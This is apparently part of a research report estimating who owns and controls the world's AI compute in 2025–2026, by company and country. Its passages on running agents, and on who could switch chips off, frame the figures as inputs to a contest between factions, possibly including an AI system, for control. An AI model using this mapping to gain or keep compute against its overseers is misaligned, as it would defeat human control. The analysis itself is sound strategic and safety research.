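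Two things should narrow the gap between the units. First, the table counts chips sold, and the newest are the most likely to be awaiting installation, so Blackwell's share of the operating stock was probably below 73 percent. Second, the jump between generations is getting smaller: Epoch AI's model gives a factor of about 2.2 from the GB300 to its successor, the VR200, compared with eight from the H200 to the GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. Even so, a fixed reserve of chips loses its share faster when measured in agents than in peak compute.

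### Power

Power is the easiest unit to observe from outside, because companies announce it and outsiders can infer it from permits and cooling equipment. But it gives only a rough idea of the number of chips. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, or at most 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and estimated 1.7 million H100e work out to about 0.9 million per gigawatt.

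Power is a much worse guide to the number of agents a site can run. On Nvidia's AA-AgentPerf figures, a megawatt of GB300s could serve up to 20 times as many agents as a megawatt of H200s, so two sites with the same power might differ by that much. Power is more useful for judging what a site could become, since its owner can keep the grid connection and replace old chips, if someone will supply new ones. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, says that its Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agentic work. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 times per chip, though "up to" probably accounts for much of the difference.

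### From chips to running agents

A stock of chips converts into running copies of an AI model as follows:

running agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

One million H100e is about 400,000 GB200 or GB300 chips. Epoch AI estimates the total output of the 3.4 million such chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second. It fitted its model of chip output to 111 benchmark runs, which implied that chips reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth. Dividing the total output by the number of chips, and then by 35, gives the number of agents each chip can run.

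| Input per request | Tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips | Agents per chip | Agents on one million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 168 | 67 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 50 | 20 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 4.2 | 1.7 million |

The middle row agrees fairly well with AA-AgentPerf, a direct measurement in which requests average about 27,000 tokens. That test measured 57.5 agents per GB300, which would mean 23 million agents on the same 400,000 chips. The agreement is partly luck, because the test ran a different model and its agents spend some of their time waiting for tools.

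The bottom row is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens each time. An agent in the middle of a task reuses most of its context. In a set of coding sessions described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), over 95 percent of the input was already in the cache. The contexts still have to fit in memory, and a GB200 rack would have room for about 40 agents per chip, or at most 16 million in all.

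Older chips would run far fewer agents. A million H200s are a million H100e, but at AA-AgentPerf's 1.4 agents per chip they would run 1.4 million agents, a sixteenth of the Blackwell figure. If an H100 does a twenty-fifth of a GB300's work, a million H100s would run about 170,000 agents at the longest context. One million H100e could therefore run between 170,000 and 67 million agents.

The whole range of estimates depends on which AI model the agents run. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sold for 7.5 times as much per token. It also guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Kimi's price roughly covered its costs. On those assumptions, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run, and the estimate of 67 million agents would fall to about 18 million. A system strong enough to contend for control might be even larger.

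Running agents faster reduces their number by more than the formula suggests, because tokens per second per chip is not constant. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that chips work most efficiently when they handle many requests at once, but then each request runs more slowly. In a test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware that Nexithon Technologies describes, 1,536 simultaneous requests each got about 32 tokens per second, for a total of 48,929. With five requests, each got 161 tokens per second, about five times as many, but the total fell by about 98 percent, to 804. A faction that needed quick reactions, for example to defend a network against intrusion, would therefore have far fewer agents than one using the same chips for research that wasn't urgent.

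A running agent also isn't equivalent to a human worker. At 35 tokens per second, it produces about 3 million tokens a day, roughly three times what Epoch AI estimates the average Meta employee used each day through AI tools. How much work those tokens accomplish depends on the model and can't be inferred from the number of chips.

### Which unit to use

| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| Who could train the strongest successor? | H100e, counting only chips with fast links to one another |
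| Who could run the largest workforce now? | Agentic inference capacity |
| Is a claimed fleet plausible, and how far could its owner upgrade it? | Power |

Most estimates of who owns AI compute are in H100 equivalents (H100e). For a contest that depends on running agents, an analyst can adjust these estimates by multiplying the Blackwell portion of a fleet's total by 1.5 and the rest by 0.5, as of mid-2026. If the adjustment changes how the factions rank, which one has the advantage depends on how long the contest would last. Training a successor takes time, so a short contest would favor the faction that can run more agents at the start.

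## Dividing the chips among large companies

In its AI Chip Owners dataset, Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. None of the five publishes a full inventory of its chips, so Epoch AI takes the number of chips each vendor has sold and works out who bought them. This is easy for Google's TPUs and much harder for Nvidia's GPUs, which go to many buyers.

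### Splitting Nvidia's sales

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers as a group. In most quarters the group is "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta is not included because it had no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia referred instead to hyperscalers, which its finance chief said meant the top five, so Meta was included.

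| Quarter ending | Group | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers | roughly 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers | about 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers | just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers | about 50% |
| January 2026 | All five hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |

The last row reflects a decline, although the share looks steady. The five companies, including Meta, accounted for about 60 percent earlier in 2025. Epoch AI puts their share at 53 percent for the quarter in the last row, so smaller buyers took a larger share that quarter.

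Epoch AI assumes these figures include GPUs that hyperscalers buy through server makers. The assumption seems safe, because direct purchases alone could hardly account for half of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Dividing the group's total among its members requires outside estimates. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. If these five companies account for 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Omdia's counts imply shares of 18 percent for Microsoft and 8.4 percent for Meta, close to Bloomberg's figures. But Epoch AI chose the 45 percent to be consistent with Bloomberg, so only the ratios between companies in Omdia's counts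 are independent evidence.

Data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and hyperscalers presumably buy few gaming cards, so dividing the estimates by 0.88 gives each company's share of data center revenue. The shares are about 21 percent for Microsoft, 11 percent for Meta, and 8 percent each for Amazon and Google.

Epoch AI had no equally good split for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024, so it checked the 2024 shares against capital spending. Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 was around $200 billion. If Meta still accounted for 11 percent of it, Meta spent $22 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 31 percent of its $72 billion in capital spending. That would be a smaller fraction than the year before, which is implausible for a company rapidly building AI data centers. A share of 13 percent implies $26 billion, or 36 percent of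 Meta's capital spending, and Epoch AI adopted roughly that share. Microsoft's 21 percent implies $42 billion of its roughly $110 billion in capital spending, and Epoch AI left that share unchanged.

Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, which alone would suggest a share of 6 percent. Epoch AI raises this to between 7 and 8 percent because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital budget on equipment. At that share, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025. Its largest project, a campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e by September, or about half of the total, which is plausible.

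Capital spending is a weaker guide to the shares of Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and Google, which spends heavily on data centers for TPUs. Epoch AI estimates about 9 percent for each in 2025, partly because Nvidia's statements imply that the cloud companies' combined share rose. Press reports that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks support these estimates. One estimate could still be too high and the other too low, because there is little evidence of how the two companies' shares differ.

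### Correcting for cheaper chips

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis as reporting that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than neoclouds do. Let P be the price that other customers pay, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the chips. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) for each chip, and the average price over all customers is

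h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

The number of chips a hyperscaler gets per dollar, relative to what the average price would suggest, is the average price divided by its own price:

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is 0.5, a 5 percent discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.026, and a 10 percent discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.056. Hyperscalers therefore get about 3 to 6 percent more chips than their share of revenue, and other buyers get 2.5 to 5 percent fewer. Microsoft accounts for 21 percent of revenue, so it gets about 22 percent of the chips. Nvidia discloses a share of revenue, while h is a share of chips, but starting from a revenue share of 50 percent would only lower the upper figure from 5.6 to 5.3 percent.

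### Chips from other vendors

Epoch AI attributes all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon because it knows of no sales to outside customers. The uncertainty about these two fleets is therefore how many chips exist, not who has them.

This is changing for TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, and expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of the year's TPU production. Estimates of Google's 2026 fleet will have to subtract Anthropic's chips.

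The evidence is weakest for AMD's chips. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, while Microsoft bought 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI considers the Meta and Microsoft figures high, since two buyers rarely make up 80 percent of a market, and it assumes a range of 30 to 60 percent for Meta's share in 2025. The estimate that Meta has about 460,000 H100e of AMD chips, a fifth of its fleet, is therefore based on one firm's figures for one year.

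### Counting CoreWeave and xAI from their power supply

Epoch AI could estimate the chips of two smaller owners without using revenue shares. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 new GPUs used 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts each, including their share of servers and other equipment. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted each quarter's increase into a number of chips, assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China and that each Blackwell chip needs 2,080 to 2,258 watts.

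This gives 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, in operation at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices and 80 percent utilization, they would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet powered bring its fleet to about 852,000 H100e. (Epoch AI puts these waiting chips at 79,000 GPUs, but its own power figures imply only about 30,000. The number is probably meant to be in H100e, which would fit the total.)

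xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, keeps nearly all its chips at two sites near Memphis. Company statements put 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells in Colossus 1, and Colossus 2 had another 110,000 Blackwells by late 2025. Together they come to about 550,000 H100e. Unlike the estimates for the hyperscalers, this one mostly leaves out chips that were still awaiting installation.

### The fleets at the end of 2025

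The ranges below for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's later work on chip users. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded numbers from the dataset, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). All shares are out of the 20 million H100e sold.

| Owner | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 25% |
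| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | – | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | – | 12% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | – | 5% |
| **Five hyperscalers** | **about 14.3 million** | – | **71%** |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | – | 3% |
| Everyone else, including Chinese owners | about 4.3 million | – | 22% |

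About three quarters of Google's compute is in TPUs. Nvidia supplied most of the other four companies' compute, with Trainium making up much of the rest at Amazon. (Network World describes half of Amazon's fleet as AMD chips, but Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon.)

Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with a range from 2.6 to 4.6 million, and that Meta had 1.7 million. If the world's operating stock was 16 million, Google's share was 21 percent and Meta's was 11 percent. CoreWeave's share rises to 5 percent when only operating chips are counted, because it had installed most of what it had bought. It is uncertain how many chips Google had yet to install. Epoch AI had earlier, in May 2026, put Google's operating fleet at around 4 million, which would leave its share at 25 percent.

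Google had more compute than Microsoft in H100e, but Microsoft might come first if compute were measured by how many agents it could run. By the end of 2025, GB200s and GB300s made up roughly two thirds of all the H100e that Nvidia had sold. Suppose these Blackwell chips made up the same share of each company's Nvidia compute. The rough conversion for agentic capacity multiplies Blackwell compute by 1.5 and the rest by 0.5, which would reduce Google's 5 million H100e to about 3.3 million and raise Microsoft's 3.5 million to nearly 4 million. This is weak evidence that Microsoft was ahead, because the factors date from mid-2026 and undervalue Google's TPUv7.

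Some sources give a lower share for the five hyperscalers. In April 2026 Epoch AI announced that they controlled about two thirds of the world's compute, up from around 60 percent at the start of 2024, and Network World reported more than 60 percent. The main reason, according to Epoch AI, is that it counted Oracle's Nvidia chips in both Oracle's fleet and the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e. The five fleets make up 68 percent of the inflated total of 21 million, and about 71 percent of the correct total of 20 million. Epoch AI fixed the error on April 15 and now gives the share as over 70 percent in its announcement.

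The published shares stop at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, which was not yet final. Some fleets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, two and a half times their size at the end of 2025. CoreWeave planned to double its power over the year. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, equal to more than half of the TPU compute Google had at the end of 2025, though some of them may belong to Anthropic.

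### Neoclouds and the unlisted quarter of Nvidia's chips

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, roughly a quarter of that, about 3.3 million H100e, belongs to owners the dataset doesn't list. This is 16 percent of the world's compute, nearly as much as Microsoft has. Epoch AI's *FAQ* divides these owners into neoclouds, national programs, businesses that run their own AI models, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories. The categories overlap because neoclouds own many of the chips in national programs. Tesla is one of the few unlisted owners with a published figure, 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

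Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own most of this remainder, which would be more than 1.6 million H100e, or about twice CoreWeave's fleet. But CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, which suggests a smaller number. If that is true of chips, those 15 companies own less than about 850,000 H100e. For neoclouds to own most of the remainder, smaller neoclouds and those in other regions, such as Asia, would have to own at least another 750,000. That is possible, since there are dozens of neoclouds, and CoreWeave has an interest in a flattering comparison. A reasonable guess is that neoclouds smaller than CoreWeave own 1 to 2 million H100e, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute.

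Little is public about the individual companies. Lambda and Nebius each earn a small fraction of CoreWeave's revenue. Crusoe's size is hard to estimate because it develops large sites for other companies' chips, including Oracle's at Abilene, and figures for its own capacity are hard to find. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks known clusters of Nvidia GPUs, lists 24,000 Hoppers at Voltage Park, another neocloud. It also lists 200,000 GB300s that Nscale has promised to Microsoft and 50,000 B300s that IREN has ordered, but as of July 2026 both had only been announced. If Nscale delivers, its contract would add about 500,000 H100e.

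Adding up known clusters would badly undercount these companies' chips. Air Street Press found only about 461,000 Hoppers in operation, though Nvidia had shipped 4 million.

Neoclouds rent much of their compute to companies that already have large fleets. One customer, which Epoch AI identifies as Microsoft, provided 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Its share fell to 45 percent in early 2026, when a second customer, almost certainly OpenAI, provided 20 percent. Microsoft rents some of this capacity to its own cloud customers. Nebius has a five-year contract with Meta worth $3 billion, or $600 million a year. That pays for about 51,000 H100e at $1.34 per hour each, the typical price Epoch AI uses for such contracts.

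Some of the unlisted chips may not be with their apparent owners. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If, as Epoch assumes, none of these came from chips it counts under the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, smuggled chips made up between a tenth and half of the unlisted chips.

### What owning a chip means

Epoch AI aims to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, but it does not use a strict legal or financial test to assign chips to them. Three kinds of arrangement complicate the assignment.

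One difficulty in dividing the chips among companies is joint ownership. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but its chips appear under xAI alone. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will also have outside co-owners.

A company may also pledge a data center as collateral for a loan and still count as its only owner. The lender could claim the hardware if the company defaulted, but before then it would normally have no say over what ran on it.

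Rental has the biggest effect on the numbers. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the table. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, but SpaceX still counts as the owner.

Different companies can fill all three roles at one site. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the campus, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The dataset lists these chips under Oracle. In a dispute, Oracle could in principle lock OpenAI out, and whoever runs the building could cut the power to both. A table of owners is therefore a better guide to who could switch a chip off than to whose AI is running on it.

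### How an error in one fleet affects the others

Nvidia's statements allow a better estimate of the hyperscalers' combined share than of any single company's. Suppose Microsoft really bought 18 percent of Nvidia's compute over the whole period, rather than the 21 percent in the dataset. If the combined share is right, the other three points, about 400,000 H100e, must belong to other members of the group. If they all belonged to Meta, the estimate of its fleet would rise from 2.3 million to 2.7 million H100e, overtaking Amazon's, and the estimate of Microsoft's would fall to about 3.1 million. The five companies would still own 71 percent of the world's compute.

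The ranges for different companies are also linked because, as Epoch AI points out, they include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. The range for Google's Nvidia fleet is 0.95 to 1.58 million H100e and Meta's is 1.42 to 2.37 million, but this slight overlap doesn't mean there is a real chance that Google has more Nvidia compute.

An error in the TPU count would also change the other companies' shares, because it would change the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to about 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. If everything else stayed fixed, Google's share of the world total would be 22 percent at the low end and 28 percent at the high end. Microsoft's share would move by only about one percentage point, in the opposite direction.

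An error in the five hyperscalers' combined share would affect the estimate for unlisted owners most. If the hyperscalers bought 5 percentage points less of Nvidia's compute than Epoch AI estimates, another 650,000 H100e would belong to other owners. The hyperscalers' share of the world total would fall only from 71 to 68 percent, but the unlisted owners' compute would grow by a fifth, from 3.3 million to nearly 4 million H100e.

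## Dividing the chips among states: national programs, China and the location of data centers

A country's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether one counts the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its government could order someone to switch off or hand over. The same data center can count toward different countries depending on the measure used.

Oracle runs a data center in Batam, Indonesia, which Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* puts at about 84,000 H100e. Counting by location assigns these chips to Indonesia, while counting by owner assigns them to the United States, because Oracle is American. To try to shut them down, Indonesia could send police to the site or cut its power, and the United States could order Oracle to lock out the chips' users.

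*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that international law recognizes a state's claim to authority both over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Ordering a company to shut down servers abroad would go further than these laws do. Even with a legal claim, a government's control depends on whether it can enforce its order, whether the company cooperates, and what the two states have agreed.

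A data center's location also determines who can attack it. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that Iranian strikes damaged two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon, an American company.

### How compute divides by country

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source for how compute is split among countries. It uses public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent of that computing power, up from 40 percent in 2019, and governments, universities and mixed owners held the rest.

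The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power, and the rest may be divided differently. Government laboratories tend to publish the specifications of their supercomputers, while companies often keep theirs secret. The public sector's true share of the total was therefore probably below 20 percent.

Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a later tally of 482 clusters from Epoch AI's database, finds a similar division, with 77.6 percent of the computing power in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. China's share is lower than in the earlier study, but this may only reflect which clusters became known. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* warns that coverage varies by company, sector and type of hardware, and the database contains only rounded figures for Chinese systems. Epoch AI's newer database of large data centers can't show whether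 China's share fell either, because it covers mostly American sites and includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

Sales data are more complete, but they show who owns the chips, not where they are. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American, and together they owned about 78 percent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. American owners' total share must be higher, because many of the smaller owners are American too.

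Most countries have little or none of this hardware. An Oxford University analysis found data centers suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Governments often promote local data centers as a way to depend less on foreign powers. Richardson and colleagues tested how far this works by finding out who runs the data centers. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for "sovereign compute" projects in each of 193 countries, then checked and extended the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment.

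Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers use investment as a rough measure of compute. They define an operator as a company that runs a facility or provides its cloud service, whether or not it owns the chips.

| | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American operator | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese operator | 8% | 5% | 0% |
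| Domestic operator, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Operator unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |
| American company in any role | 27% | 68% | 93% |

American companies therefore operate relatively few of the projects, but these include the largest ones. Among projects with a known operator, those run by American companies account for about three quarters of the investment. The last row also counts American companies that own, finance or supply hardware to a project. AI projects depend almost entirely on American suppliers. All the GPUs that the researchers could identify in these projects were American designs.

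In a short contest, dependence on a chip supplier matters less than dependence on an operator. An operator can switch off chips already in place, while an export ban can only stop new deliveries.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to today's fleets. It counts planned projects, which may never open. The researchers searched for sovereign projects, so they may have missed ordinary commercial clouds. Chinese projects are underreported. Data collection also stopped in the third quarter of 2024, and more than half of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025 was sold later.

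Richardson and colleagues use their results to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They start from a figure by Synergy Research Group, which puts 54 percent of capacity in the United States, and add the foreign capacity that American companies operate:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the figure for AI projects, 0.56 instead of 0.48, raises the result from 76 to 80 percent. But Synergy's 54 percent covers hyperscale data centers in general, and AI chips are more concentrated. The sales data also suggest that 76 percent is too low for AI, because US companies' chips alone make up at least 78 percent, and the United States can claim authority over those chips anywhere.

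The country split in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a similar figure. If 75 percent of AI compute is in the United States, 15 percent is in China and American companies operate 56 percent of the remaining 10 percent, the American total is about 81 percent. Around 80 percent therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the share that Washington could claim, though not of the share it could actually command.

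### China's official and smuggled chips

Chinese customers officially held a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's legal sales since 2022, mostly of export-limited models such as the H20, account for about 400,000 of that. Huawei is now the largest source, with an estimated output of about 530,000 H100e in 2025 alone.

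Smuggled chips could more than double the total. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e, most of which seem to have passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Several cases show that the trade is real:

- Earlier research by Grunewald and Fist estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024.
- Black-market sales reportedly exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter of 2025, after the United States banned the H20.
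- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia.

These cases don't establish where in the range the true figure lies, and even the Supermicro case would account for only a small part of it. At $50,000 per GPU, roughly Epoch AI's upper estimate of a Blackwell rack's cost per chip, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 Blackwells, or 125,000 H100e.

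Including smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.3 to 2.7 million H100e, or 7 to 13 percent of the world's stock. A faction that started with all the compute in China would have between a quarter and a little over half as much as Google. It would probably be even further behind in the number of agents it could run, since Chinese customers have no officially imported Blackwells. Smuggled Blackwells and the H20's large memory would narrow that gap.

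Chinese companies also rent advanced American chips in other countries, which US rules still allowed in early 2026. The figures above leave these chips out. At some large sites, it is unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a campus in Johor, Malaysia, has 584,000 H100e, more than Nvidia had officially sold to China since 2022, but does not identify their owner. Malaysia could cut power to the campus, but it isn't clear which other government, if any, could give the owner orders.

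### What Horinger shows about Huawei's fleet

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much compute the company's chips deliver once installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to infer when each building began operating, based on signs such as spinning cooling-tower fans and parked cars. The first building opened by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. Two more opened in May and August 2026, bringing the campus to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts. A fourth should raise the total to 104,000 H100e at the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028.

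Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how the researchers used pictures to estimate the number of chips. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the servers use. They then inferred which chip models were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for installation time. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The cooling equipment on the four finished buildings can handle 286 megawatts, which is between the capacities of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and the electrical substation (304 megawatts).

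The power estimate therefore seems sound, but the number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has filled about 76 percent of each building, the occupancy rate reported for the wider development zone. If Huawei had filled the three operating buildings completely, they would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

In its November 2026 report on Horinger, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. With Epoch AI's later figure of 1.475 million H100e for Colossus 2, the share would be 5.5 percent. Oracle's site in Batam is small for an American company but has slightly more compute than Horinger.

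Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200. A Chinese data center full of Ascends would therefore have about 40 percent as much compute with the same power supply, so electricity does not explain the gap. Huawei's next chip may not improve compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects the fifth building to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs and add 37,000 H100e, or roughly half an H100 per chip, less than the 910C delivers.

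Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce about 100 times as much compute. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. China's share of world compute is therefore likely to fall unless the country can import more chips.

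### Whether H200s are reaching China

Imports could raise China's share much faster. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. A million H200s, which count as a million H100e, would nearly double China's official holdings and raise the number of agents it could run by an even larger proportion.

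Approval has not yet led to a clear change in supply. Nvidia received licenses but had shipped no H200s under them by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI. ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026), written after Huawei's annual conference, reports that no new advanced Nvidia or AMD chips are going into China, and that the AI developer DeepSeek is replacing Nvidia chips with Ascends. A general remark in a trade magazine is weaker evidence than shipment figures and could easily miss a few small deliveries, though a million H200s would be harder to miss.

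McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the administration approved the sales partly because it thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. He compares the two companies' chips and production capacity and concludes that Huawei is not catching up. Horinger's figures support this conclusion.

### National programs and what they have running

Many governments now promote national AI build-outs. Nvidia calls this market "sovereign AI" and got 15 percent of its data center revenue from it in 2025. Epoch AI describes the phrase as a marketing term without a clear definition. Companies, often neoclouds outside the United States, usually own the projects that governments promote.

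Nvidia's sales almost tripled in 2025, so perhaps 8 to 9 million of its 13 million H100e shipped that year. If national programs received 15 percent of those, they bought about 1.3 million H100e, or 6 to 7 percent of the world's stock. They would then hold up to two fifths of the Nvidia chips whose owners Epoch AI does not list. These estimates are rough because national programs may pay higher prices than hyperscalers and may not have installed everything they bought.

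According to Nvidia, most of this demand came from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Those five countries therefore probably shared most of the 1.3 million H100e, an average of up to 260,000 each. The Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are not on the list, which suggests that their programs had bought less by then. Hyperscalers' data centers would add to the compute located in these countries.

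Announced figures are far larger. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists the UAE at 23.1 million H100e, Saudi Arabia at 7.2 million, South Korea at 5.1 million, France at 2.4 million and India at 1.2 million. The world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025, so the ranking must include unbuilt clusters. Its figures aren't reliable upper limits either, because it lists China at 400,000 H100e, less than half of China's official holdings.

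The UAE shows how far announced capacity can exceed operating capacity. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon. Yet Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, still put the first data center's current compute at zero.

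| Site | Running in 2026 (H100e) | Projected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 | 253,000 from December 2026; 2.0 million in January 2028 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 141,000 in early 2028 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | No growth projected |

The December date for Stargate UAE is uncertain. The latest detailed satellite image is from November 2025, when the first two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, whose opening had been delayed by more than a year.

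The United States may also limit how fast the site grows. G42, an Emirati company that the Commerce Department calls the country's national AI champion, will probably own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. Reported agreements allow G42 or Oracle to acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips per year. The 253,000 H100e expected in the first phase equal about 100,000 Blackwells, or one year's allowance. The UAE could therefore need Washington's approval for each year's expansion, even with the chips on its own soil and owned by an Emirati company.

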